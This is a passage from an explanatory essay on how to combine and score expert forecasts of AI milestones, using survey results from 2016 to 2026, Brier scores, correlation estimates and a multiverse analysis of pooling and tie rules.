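Assuming independence would be a more serious problem if more milestones had resolved. Suppose that researchers give 20 milestones a probability of 0.50 each and 15 arrive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of 15 or more arriving is 2%, and the test would reject the forecasts as too pessimistic. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, the chance is 21%, so one period of unusually fast progress would be enough to explain the result.

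Another likely source of shared error is that the 2016 survey asked when each milestone would be feasible for a well-resourced lab, but the test counted only milestones that someone had achieved and made public. Zhang and colleagues note that language models may already have been capable of some tasks, such as writing a good history essay, although they knew of nobody who had tested them on those exact milestones. A lack of testing lowers the count across many milestones at once, which a simulation that draws each milestone separately can't represent.

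### Estimating correlation when few milestones have resolved

The most direct method is to compare totals across several periods. With m milestones at 0.50 in each period, let V be the average squared difference between the share that arrived and 0.50. Rearranging the formula for the spread of a count gives

ρ = (4mV − 1) / (m − 1)

Suppose that a panel rates ten different milestones as toss-ups in each of four periods, and 2, 6, 8 and 4 of them arrive. Then V = 0.05 and ρ = (4 × 10 × 0.05 − 1) / 9 ≈ 0.11. If five had arrived in the first period instead of two, the estimate would be only 0.01. Forty resolved milestones are more than most AI panels have, but the estimate of ρ is still imprecise because they cover only four periods. An estimate from a single period is even less reliable. The 2020 House toss-ups alone would give a correlation close to 1, which is inconsistent with the more even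 results of other years.

A panel can instead ask its experts for conditional probabilities, such as "If M4 arrives on time, how likely is M5?" For two milestones A and B, let c be the probability of B if A arrives. The correlation is

ρ = p_A × (c − p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B))

For M4 and M5, both at 0.50, this simplifies to 2c − 1, so an answer of 0.60 implies a correlation of 0.2. An answer of 0.65 would imply 0.3, so experts need to answer precisely. Asking how likely M5 is if M4 fails provides a check. The two answers should average 0.50 here, so an expert who says 0.60 and 0.50 has to revise one of them.

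*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) tested several ways of asking people about correlations. Correlations that people stated directly varied less than those calculated from other kinds of answers. Training and experience with the subject helped somewhat, and averaging one person's estimates from several methods could also improve them. A panel might therefore benefit from asking each expert for both a correlation and a conditional probability, though the study doesn't show that AI experts would be good at estimating correlations.

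Changes in forecasts also provide evidence. When new information leads an expert to move the dates of many milestones earlier, the expert presumably sees a common cause. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the pooled forecasts for 13 of 18 milestones were earlier in 2019 than in 2016. If coin flips had decided each direction, 13 or more would have moved earlier only about 5% of the time. The evidence is weak because the surveys had different respondents and slightly different questions.

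Differences between experts' forecasts are a poor guide to whether milestones will arrive early or late together. Zhang and colleagues tested whether researchers who expected human-level AI sooner also expected the milestones sooner, and found no significant relationship. The milestones could still be correlated, because a new training method can bring several forward at once even if no researcher's forecasts took that possibility into account.

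Correlations can also differ between pairs of milestones. Writing an essay and writing a novel both depend on language models, while assembling LEGO and folding laundry depend on robotics. If the milestones all have the same probability, the correlations affect the standard deviation of the total only through their average. A forecaster can therefore estimate that average by asking about a sample of pairs, some within these groups and some between them.

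Whatever the source of the estimate, the forecaster should report results for several values of ρ. In the small example, the standard deviation is 1.15 with no correlation, 1.40 with ρ = 0.1 and 1.62 with ρ = 0.2. A single ρ for the whole list can't be much higher, because the correlation between M1 (probability 0.80) and M6 (probability 0.25) can't exceed about 0.29, even if M6 never arrives without M1.

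## How expert forecasts of AI milestones have turned out

Published forecasts of AI milestones have both overestimated and underestimated progress, but most of the large errors since 2021 have been underestimates of how well AI would do on tests. Nearly all of these forecasts were dates, probabilities or scores rather than ratings. They can show whether experts tend to expect milestones too early or too late, and how well experts distinguish near milestones from distant ones, but not how often milestones rated "likely" arrive. An expert who writes 70% might have chosen either "likely" or "leaning yes" on a rating form.

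### A total that was nearly right

In 2016 Katja Grace, who runs the forecasting project AI Impacts, surveyed 352 AI researchers about 32 tasks, from folding laundry to winning the World Series of Poker, as Alexander recounts in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Respondents gave the number of years until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

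One analyst scored the median answers in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. To allow for the year of development, the analyst used the probabilities for 5.5 years after the survey. By the time of scoring, AI had publicly done ten of the 32 tasks. Linear interpolation between each task's dates gives an expected count of 9.2, close to the actual ten.

To calculate the Brier score, the analyst rounded each probability down to the nearest one for which respondents had given a date, and raised any probability below 10% to 10%.

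| Recorded probability | Milestones | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The score is then

(6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) / 32 = 6.80 / 32 ≈ 0.21

The score would have been 0.26 if the experts' predicted time to every milestone had been multiplied by 1.5, and 0.29 if it had been divided by 1.5. Their overall sense of how fast AI would progress was therefore about right.

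The experts were less good at picking which milestones would arrive. Giving all 32 a probability of 31%, the share that arrived, would also have scored 0.21. Nobody knew that share in advance, but using any single probability between 20% and 40% for all of them would have scored 0.23 or better.

The next table converts these forecasts into rough ratings by matching each interpolated probability to the nearest working value from the small example.

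| Closest rating | Working value | Milestones | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| likely | 0.85 | 2 | 1 |
| leaning yes | 0.65 | 1 | 1 |
| toss-up | 0.50 | 6 | 2 |
| leaning no | 0.35 | 3 | 0 |
| unlikely | 0.15 | 20 | 6 |

The expected count is 9.4, again close to ten, and the Brier score is 0.23. But "unlikely" milestones arrived 30% of the time, twice as often as the working value implies, while milestones in the middle categories arrived less often than their values implied, so the errors cancelled in the total. Thirteen of the 20 "unlikely" milestones had the same median answers, a 10% chance after five years and a 50% chance after ten. Four of those 13 arrived, and nobody could have picked out those four from the respondents' round numbers. No expert chose these categories, so the table shows only the problems that would have arisen in mapping categories to probabilities.

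### Who decides whether a milestone was reached

The analyst's 90% range for the number of milestones reached was 7 to 15, which is wide for past events. A forecaster who scores milestones needs a rule for disputed outcomes.

StarCraft II is a good example. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat 99.8% of human players but not the very best, and the survey asked about beating "the best human" players. The analyst first counted this as reached, reading it as professionals in general, and then changed the judgement after Alexander objected. Alexander also persuaded the analyst that AI could now explain its moves in a computer game. Together the two corrections raised the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21, but the entire change came from the second one. StarCraft II had a recorded probability of 50%, so it scored 0.25 whichever way it went. A milestone recorded at 10% changes the average by

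(0.81 − 0.01) / 32 = 0.025

Soon afterwards the analyst accepted that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could write a high-scoring high-school essay, but left that milestone out because the chatbot came out after the cut-off. Including it would have raised the score to 0.24, almost as bad as answering 50% to everything. If five more disputed milestones recorded at 10% had been counted as reached, the score would have been about 0.34.

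Other disputes were about method. One task required a system to write sorting code from only a description of a sorted list and some examples, and readers disagreed about whether a model that had seen such code in training qualified. AI had not beaten the best human players at Angry Birds, which the experts had thought one of the easiest tasks, but no lab seemed to have tried very hard.

Judgments also differ on whether some milestones have been reached. In their test of the same survey, Zhang and colleagues counted what appears to be the Atari milestone as reached, while Alexander and the analyst did not. Within a single article, Alexander counts transcribing speech and building a 3D scene from a video as reached in his table for the 2016 survey but not in his table for a later survey.

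Even a benchmark score can be ambiguous. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) scored forecasts for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and took 69.6% as the best result by the end of June 2023. Weeks later, GPT-4 reached 84.3% with a tool that runs code. A reader asked whether this score would count towards the next deadline, and another answered that the rules excluded calculators. That restriction was in a comment on a related question and may not have been in the question's own text.

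Naming the judges in advance avoids some of this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) resolves when more than half of the institute's panel agrees that AGI exists, so an exact tie counts as "not yet". The rule is clear, but panelists have to forecast each other's opinions as well as the technology.

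### The underestimates since 2021

In the summer of 2022 Grace asked a new group of about 740 researchers the same questions. By Alexander's count, nine milestones then came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. None could have come later, because he was writing in 2023 and the earliest median date was 2024. The early arrivals still count heavily against the forecasts, because eight of the nine came before the date by which experts had given them a 10% chance of happening. If the experts were well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever arrive that early.

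AI had already reached several of the nine milestones when the survey went out. An AI called Pluribus had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, yet the median forecast for that milestone was 2027. Respondents may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something already done. But that doesn't explain the forecasts of four to ten years for the five milestones that ChatGPT met about three months after the survey.

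Alexander's explanation is that many respondents express difficulty as a distance from the present. "Hard but not impossible" might become six years whether the survey takes place in 2016 or 2022. If respondents had done only this, their forecast dates would have moved later by the full six years between the surveys, whereas the dates would not have moved if respondents had stuck to their original forecasts. The median change was three years. Experts who rate milestones in words could do the same by answering, for instance, "leaning yes" to any moderately hard task with a deadline five years off. A panel can check for this by asking its experts about the same deadline date again a year later.

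The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar error in a tournament it ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts in fields such as AI and climate change or "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that participants had assigned to what happened in AI.

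| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Whether 21.4% was a bad forecast for one range of scores depends on how wide the range is. The Olympiad forecast is easier to judge. On that milestone, the experts' Brier score was (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84 and the superforecasters' was about 0.95. A rating of "unlikely", mapped to 0.15, would have scored 0.72. A scale with few categories can protect forecasters from overconfidence, although it slightly worsens their score each time an improbable milestone isn't reached.

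According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, experts and superforecasters performed about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Individual forecasters did no better than simple forecasts that assumed no change or extended the trend. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. Participants overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

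Steinhardt's record is more mixed. In 2021 he commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores. The forecast for MATH a year later was 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. His own forecasts for the following year were good. The outcome was at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He had also written down his reasons beforehand, and when he checked them he found that he had forgotten one important source of improvement, more training data.

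The forecasts of the institute's continuing expert panel have also been too low on a coding test. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That score was on the problems for the third quarter of 2025. The set changes over time, so later scores may be lower, but the forecast will still resolve at 33% or more.

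A reader's comment under the institute's post makes the gap look smaller. The subset had 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a score of 14% would have been about two, so the forecast missed by about three problems. The four best earlier models had solved one problem each, but three different problems in total. The commenter therefore argued that capabilities across all models had improved less than the single best score suggests. That is a fair point about AI progress, but the experts were asked about the single best score.

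In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. With more than seven months left in the year, both forecasts looked too low.

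Most of these misses concern the same rapid improvement in language models. They are strong evidence that experts underestimated it, but they provide far fewer independent tests than there were questions.

### Right about scores, wrong about revenue

Forecasters who expected fast progress did better in 2025. The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people around the end of 2024 about what would happen over the following year. Respondents were self-selected and mostly recruited online, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared their median forecasts with the outcomes.

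| Question | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
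| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

An outcome should be as likely to fall above a median forecast as below it. Five of these seven outcomes fell above, and seven coin flips would produce five or more heads 23% of the time. The directions alone therefore show no clear bias, although the revenue forecast was too low by almost half.

Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave a starting value based on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true value at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion. Some forecasters had better information about the benchmarks, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open and the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 24%.

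The survey also included yes-or-no questions on whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level in four areas. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy. All three levels rose, so the expected count was 1.55 and the actual count was 3. The Brier score was

(0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

The fourth area was persuasion, with a forecast of 40%, but OpenAI dropped that category during the year and the organisers left the question unresolved. Counting it as a "no", because the level never rose, would have improved the score to 0.23, taking the forecasts from worse than answering 50% every time to better.

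Eli Lifland, who had to make such decisions, also works at one of the organisations behind the survey. He kept his own entry anonymous for that reason, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later, so a good record over one year is weak evidence about whose long-term view is right.

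### Two lists for 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, published two lists of five tasks on the blog Planned Obsolescence. As far as she knew, AI could not yet do any of them. She thought AI "probably will" be able to do those on one list by the end of the year and "probably still won't" be able to do those on the other, and was about 80% confident in each call. In effect, she used two ratings and stated the probability each one stood for, 0.80 and 0.20. Her interim scoring appeared in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

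| Area | Probably will (0.80) | Status on 13 August | Probably still won't (0.20) | Status on 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | reached | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | not reached |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | not reached |
| Video | Make a coherent 4-minute film | not yet, but on track | Make a 10-minute film of festival standard | not reached |
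| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | probably reached | Make an excellent text game or visual novel | not reached |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | reached | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | ambiguous |

The expected number of tasks reached by the end of the year is 5 × 0.80 + 5 × 0.20 = 5. If the tasks are independent, the chance that at least four of the five calls in one list come right is

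0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.328 + 0.410 ≈ 0.74

and the chance that both lists do that well is 0.74² ≈ 0.54.

The tasks are probably not independent, because unexpectedly fast progress in AI would help with most of them. Let a be the number of "probably will" tasks that AI reaches and b the number of "probably still won't" tasks. Then

tasks reached = a + b

correct calls = a + (5 − b)

Fast progress increases both a and b. These increases add up in the number of tasks reached but offset each other in the number of correct calls. The next table shows the size of these effects, using the shared progress factor from the earlier simulation, again weighted 0.31.

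| Overall progress | Expected tasks reached | Correct "will" calls | Correct "won't" calls | All correct calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation slower | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| As expected | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 1 standard deviation faster | 6.6 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 7.9 |
| 2 standard deviations faster | 8.1 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

The expected number of correct calls is 7.9 in both a slow year and a fast one, although AI reaches almost twice as many tasks in the fast one. A reader therefore can't tell from a score of eight out of ten alone whether Cotra judged the speed of progress well. Scoring the two lists separately, or checking how far the number of tasks reached was from five, would reveal the difference.

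Her interim results show the same thing for outcomes. The table gives the results as if the year had ended on 13 August, counting the uncertain cases as reached one at a time.

| Tasks counted as reached | Number reached | Correct calls |
|---|---|---|
| Pokémon and the Olympiad problem | 2 | 7 |
| Also the visual novel | 3 | 8 |
| Also the mathematics paper | 4 | 7 |
| Also the birthday party | 5 | 8 |

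The number of tasks reached ranges from two to five, but the number of correct calls hardly changes. Cotra herself estimated that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. The deadline had not yet passed, as with the OECD panel's forecasts for 2026.

Some of the uncertain cases may never be settled. AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open mathematical questions by August, but several people doubted that the agents could write up their results well enough for a journal. Cotra had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, so she considered the task done in spirit. She also used two AI models to help with the scoring, and their answers about the birthday party differed. One answer was that it had probably happened somewhere without anyone documenting it, and the other was that it had not happened.

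The wording of the Slay the Spire 2 task also changed. The January version did not mention a limit on the human's practice, but the August version referred to a top player with 50 hours of practice, which makes the task easier for AI. The change did not affect the August result, but it could affect a close one.

Cotra's numerical forecasts were less successful. She had expected that by December AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. In March, Planned Obsolescence (2026) called this much too conservative, because METR had put Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February. She now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. However, METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than her original forecast range for December, and uncertainty that large in the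 outcome would make her forecast hard to score.

She also gave probabilities for four extreme developments in 2026: 10% for the near-complete automation of AI research, 5% and 2.5% for two others, and 0.5% for an unrecoverable loss of control over AI. On a five-step scale, all four would be rated "unlikely". If each were given the working value of 0.15, the expected number to occur would be 0.60, compared with 0.18 from her own probabilities.

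### "Unlikely", but by when?

Few surveys ask AI experts to choose from ordered verbal categories, and the best-known recent example can't be scored. It comes from AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. A panel of 24 researchers worked on the report and drew on a survey of 475 others, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up existing AI systems would produce AGI.

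This supports a majority call. Most respondents were on the no side, by a margin that no tie rule could reverse. It does not support a probability, because the 76% combines two categories and the words had no agreed values. Suppose that "unlikely" means 0.25 and "very unlikely" 0.05, the midpoints from Grace and colleagues' question about AI's reasons. If all of the 76% chose "very unlikely" and everyone else was at even odds, the average would be

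0.76 × 0.05 + 0.24 × 0.50 ≈ 0.16

If all of the 76% chose "unlikely" and everyone else was at 0.95, it would be

0.76 × 0.25 + 0.24 × 0.95 ≈ 0.42

The headline figure is compatible with either average.

The statement also has no deadline, so the passing of a date can never show that the doubters were right. If AGI came from a mixture of larger models and new methods, judges would have to decide how much novelty takes a system beyond "existing" approaches. The answers also don't show when respondents expect AGI, because someone who expects a new method to produce it within ten years could have answered "very unlikely" without contradiction.

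## Measuring how much the rules change the forecast

Nobody can check the assumptions needed to turn the AAAI survey's 76% into a probability. But a forecaster who has every expert's ratings can measure how much such assumptions change the forecast by recalculating it under each reasonable set of rules.

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes uncertainty analysis, which estimates how far the result could move, from sensitivity analysis, which identifies the choices responsible for the movement. People often confuse the two. A forecaster needs both, and one set of calculations can provide them.

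### Running every combination

Steegen et al. (2016) developed a method for this in psychology and named it multiverse analysis. They took a published study of women's fertility, religiosity and political attitudes and listed five data-preparation choices that could reasonably have been made differently, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile. They then repeated the original analysis for every consistent combination of options, 120 for the study's first sample and 210 for its second. The original result for religiosity in the first sample was statistically significant, but only 7 of the 120 combinations gave a significant result.

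Much of the variation in the second sample came from one ambiguous answer option. Women could describe themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner", which fits some single women and some women in relationships. For social attitudes, the effect was nearly always significant if these women counted as single and never significant if they counted as being in a relationship. A rating of "toss-up" is similarly ambiguous.

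Applied to ratings, the method has five steps.

1. List every choice: the mapping, the pooling rule, the tie rule, the panel and the assumed correlation.
2. Give each choice its defensible options.
3. Remove combinations that are inconsistent or that duplicate others.
4. Calculate the forecast for each remaining combination.
5. Report the range, and find the choice that causes most of it.

The second step requires the most judgement. Short et al. (2026) note in *Multicurious* that researchers' choices are often defensible but seldom have a strong theoretical basis, so there is usually more than one candidate. But adding every conceivable option is a mistake. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) cites a critic who objected that one large multiverse analysis overstated the uncertainty because most of its combinations were inferior. For example, a toss-up value of 0.30 would be a bad option alongside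 the working values because it would put a toss-up below "leaning no".

*Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) tried 3,072 combinations of analysis choices on the data of an earlier study. Only six reproduced all four original outcomes, and about a third reversed the direction of at least one finding. Running this kind of check on a panel's ratings takes far less computing, and a spreadsheet can handle the small example.

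### Changing one choice at a time

The starting forecast for the small example averages all four experts' ratings, using the working values and counting a toss-up as 0.50. The next table shows the effect of changing one choice at a time. The wider mapping uses 0.95, 0.70, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.05, and the last row counts each undecided milestone as half.

| Change | Forecast total |
|---|---|
| None | 3.31 |
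| Toss-up at 0.40 | 3.14 |
| Toss-up at 0.60 | 3.49 |
| Wider mapping | 3.40 |
| Without expert A | 3.07 |
| Without expert D | 3.58 |
| Majority rule | 3.50 |

Every total is between 3.07 and 3.58, so the choice of rules changes the total by about half a milestone at most. If we look only at the totals, the choice between averaging and majority rule seems to hardly matter.

Both conclusions would be wrong, because this method never changes two things together. Saltelli and colleagues point out that if three inputs can vary within a cube, changing one at a time from the centre tests only points inside a sphere that fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space. The arithmetic is similar for ratings, which involve separate options instead of continuous inputs. Ten choices with two options each have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and changing one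 at a time covers 11 of them.

Analysts still change one thing at a time partly because the results are easy to explain, since any difference in the forecast must come from that change. Saltelli and colleagues suggest that analysts may also avoid an honest analysis because it could give an inconveniently wide range.

### All the combinations for the small example

Two mappings, three panels, two pooling rules and three treatments of ties make 36 combinations. Nine are duplicates because the mapping doesn't affect majority results, so 27 remain. In the averaged rows below, "low", "middle" and "high" mean that a toss-up rating counts as 0.40, 0.50 or 0.60. In the majority rows, they mean that an undecided milestone counts as a no, as half or as a yes.

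| Pooling | Panel | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, working values | all four | 3.14 | 3.31 | 3.49 |
| Average, working values | without A | 2.87 | 3.07 | 3.27 |
| Average, working values | without D | 3.42 | 3.58 | 3.75 |
| Average, wider values | all four | 3.23 | 3.40 | 3.58 |
| Average, wider values | without A | 2.88 | 3.08 | 3.28 |
| Average, wider values | without D | 3.58 | 3.75 | 3.92 |
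| Majority rule | all four | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Majority rule | without A | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Majority rule | without D | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |

The full range is 2 to 5, almost six times as wide as the range from changing one choice at a time. The averaged results alone range from 2.87 to 3.92, still twice as wide as the one-at-a-time range, because several small changes in the same direction add up.

These 27 numbers are not a probability distribution. Averaged results outnumber majority results two to one only because the table includes two mappings, and a third would make it three to one. The range also leaves out chance variation in how many milestones are reached. Even if the starting probabilities are exactly right and the milestones are independent, that number has a standard deviation of 1.15, which is larger than the entire range of the averaged forecasts.

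### Finding the choice that matters most

*Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to rank the choices by how much they affect the result. The analyst changes one choice while holding the others fixed, measures how far the result moves, and repeats this for every combination of the other choices. The average movement is the choice's typical effect, and the largest is its worst case.

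They applied the method to a disputed claim that hurricanes with female names are deadlier. One of the seven choices was whether to use the logarithm of the damage a hurricane caused. Averaged over the other choices, its own effect was 0.1% of its total effect, so it would have looked unimportant in a simple regression. When they included its combinations with other choices, it ranked third.

The next table applies their procedure to the small example, measuring each movement as the gap between the highest and lowest total.

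| Choice | Changed alone | Average movement | Largest movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Treatment of ties | 0.35 | 0.80 | 3.00 |
| Panel | 0.52 | 1.06 | 2.00 |
| Pooling rule | 0.19 | 0.78 | 1.51 |

The row for the mapping uses only the averaged results, because majority rule has no mapping to change.

The pooling rule seemed to matter little when changed alone because majority rule with half-counted ties happens to give 3.5, close to the 3.31 from averaging. With other panels or tie rules, the two methods differ by 0.78 on average. The choice of panel has the largest typical effect, and the treatment of ties has the largest maximum effect. The mapping, which people probably argue about most when designing a scale, matters least here. It would matter more on a list with mostly one-sided ratings, where errors in the mapping would no longer cancel.

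Such rankings depend on what the forecaster put on the list, as Rewolinski and colleagues say of their own scores. This list omits the wording of the milestones, which can matter more than anything in the table, and no pooling rule can make up for vague wording. Sarma and colleagues report that the framing of a question shifts experts' dates for the same AI capability by 10 to 15 years. In the survey with a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, the median for the full automation of labour was 2116.

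### Why averages move smoothly and majorities jump

Averaging gives each of n experts 1/n of the influence, whatever the others say. Dropping one expert therefore changes the expected count by

(panel's count − dropped expert's count) / (n − 1)

which is (3.31 − 4.05) / 3 ≈ −0.25 for A and (3.31 − 2.50) / 3 ≈ +0.27 for D. On a larger panel the effect shrinks further. The effect of the toss-up value is just as predictable. Seven of the 24 ratings are toss-ups, so raising the value by 0.10 raises the average probability by 7/24 × 0.10 ≈ 0.03, or about 0.17 milestones out of six.

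Under majority rule, an expert's vote affects the total only when it decides a milestone, and then it changes the total by one milestone or half of one. Without A, the panel votes no on M3 by two to one and on M5 by one to none, which leaves two yes calls and M4 still undecided. Without D, the panel votes yes on both M3 and M5, which makes four yes calls, again with M4 undecided. M5's average differs only slightly between these two panels, at 0.45 without A and 0.55 without D, but its majority call changes from no to yes.

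The contrast in the large table is partly due to the options for ties, which are much more extreme for majority rule. If an undecided milestone counted as 0.40 or 0.60, the full panel's total would range only from 3.2 to 3.8. Dropping an expert would still make the total jump, to about 2.5 without A or 4.5 without D.

Averaging gives smooth results but can hide disagreement, as in M3, where a two-two split produces 0.60. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices such as country rankings, describes the same effect in weighted sums, where a surplus in one component can offset a deficit in another. This is acceptable if the aim is a single probability, but readers would also want to know that the panel disagrees.

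Majority rule instead ignores how strong each view is. The handbook describes a similar loss in an index that records only whether a country is above the mean, so a country 300% above it gets the same score as one 25% above it. A forecaster can report both the votes, which show M3's split, and the averages, which show how strongly each side feels.

### A limit on the tie rule's effect

The number of undecided milestones sets a limit on how much the tie rule can change the share called yes. If y milestones are yes calls and u of the m milestones are undecided, the share is lowest when every undecided milestone counts as a no, at y/m, and highest when every one counts as a yes, at (y + u)/m. The difference is

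largest effect on the share = u / m

For the small example this is 3/6, or 50 percentage points. For the OECD's weighted numeracy result, with 14 of 56 questions undecided, it is 25 points.

Leaving out the undecided milestones can't exceed the limit either. It gives a share of y/(m − u), which in the example is 2/3, between the lowest share of 2/6 and the highest of 5/6. The share always falls within that range if the panel has decided at least one milestone, because leaving ties out is the same as assuming that they divide in the same proportion as the rest.

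The limit applies to rules for milestones that are already undecided. A rule that turns individual toss-ups into votes can also overturn a majority. With two yes votes, one no vote and seven toss-ups, counting the toss-ups as no votes changes the result from 2–1 for yes to 8–2 for no. If such rules are allowed, u should also count every milestone where the number of toss-ups is at least the leading side's margin. This adds no milestones in the small example, because M2 has a margin of three votes and only one toss-up.

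A panel can use the formula before debating tie rules. If the organisers want the tie rule to move the share by no more than 10 percentage points on a list of 40 milestones, they can accept up to four undecided milestones. If there are more, they should improve the wording of the milestones or ask additional experts.

### When the range matters for a decision

A wide range of forecasts is harmless if they all lead to the same action. Suppose a funder will start a training programme if the expected count is at least 2.5. All 18 averaged results in the large table are above that, so the funder can go ahead without settling on a mapping, a toss-up value or a panel. With a threshold of 3, two of the 18 results are too low, both from the panel without A and with toss-ups set at 0.40. The funder can then focus on whether A's optimism is well founded.

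The milestones that account for most of the range may not matter to the decision. In the earlier example, preparing for a capability is worthwhile if its probability is above 0.25. M4 is the most evenly balanced milestone on the list, but its probability is at least 0.40 under every option, so preparing is justified whichever option is used. All four experts voted no on M6, yet the decision about it depends on the rules. Its probability starts at exactly 0.25, falls to 0.22 without A and to 0.18 with the wider mapping, and rises to 0.28 without D.

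This example also shows why majority rule is a poor guide to such decisions. It divides milestones at 50%, so a planner who needs to know whether a probability is above 25% can't tell from a "no".

The assumed correlation isn't in the large table because it doesn't affect the expected count, but it does change the chance of an unusually high or low total. Under the starting forecast, the chance that AI reaches at least five of the six milestones is 15% if the milestones are independent and about 26% with the shared progress factor used earlier. An organisation that would act if that chance were at least 20% therefore needs to estimate the correlation.

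Sarma and colleagues recommend tying forecasts to choices in this way and naming in advance the observations that would prompt a reassessment, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own. When a forecast is close to a threshold, naming such observations may be more useful than arguing further about the rules.

### Would percentages be better?

If experts gave percentages, the forecaster would not need a mapping or a value for toss-ups. With all four experts and averaging, the expected count ranges from 3.14 to 3.58 depending on those two choices, so percentages would remove a modest source of variation. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, goes further, favouring full probability distributions and considering qualitative language inadequate on its own. A forecaster can also convert percentages to categories later, but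 cannot recover an expert's percentage from a rating of "likely".

Asking experts for percentages instead of categories would not remove the larger sources of variation. Someone would still have to choose the panel and the pooling rule, and experts could still answer 50% to mean "I don't know", as they can with "toss-up". The gain in accuracy may also be small, since a well-calibrated expert's Brier score worsens by only about 3% when five categories replace exact percentages.

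Asking only for categories makes sense when busy experts would skip a form that demands exact figures, or when a panel wants to compare its answers with an earlier round that used only words. Otherwise, the best form asks for a category, with its range printed beside it, and a percentage from those willing to give one. For dangerous capabilities that are very unlikely, percentages would also remove the need for extra categories near zero.

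### What to publish

Anyone who wants to check a forecast made from ratings needs five things.

- The raw ratings, for each expert and milestone. Names can stay private, but each expert's answers should stay together so that readers can spot opposing camps.
- The mapping, with the reason for its values.
- The tie rule, and the date on which the panel fixed it.
- The number of undecided milestones, which gives the limit on the tie rule's effect.
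- Results under at least two rules, such as averaging and majority rule.

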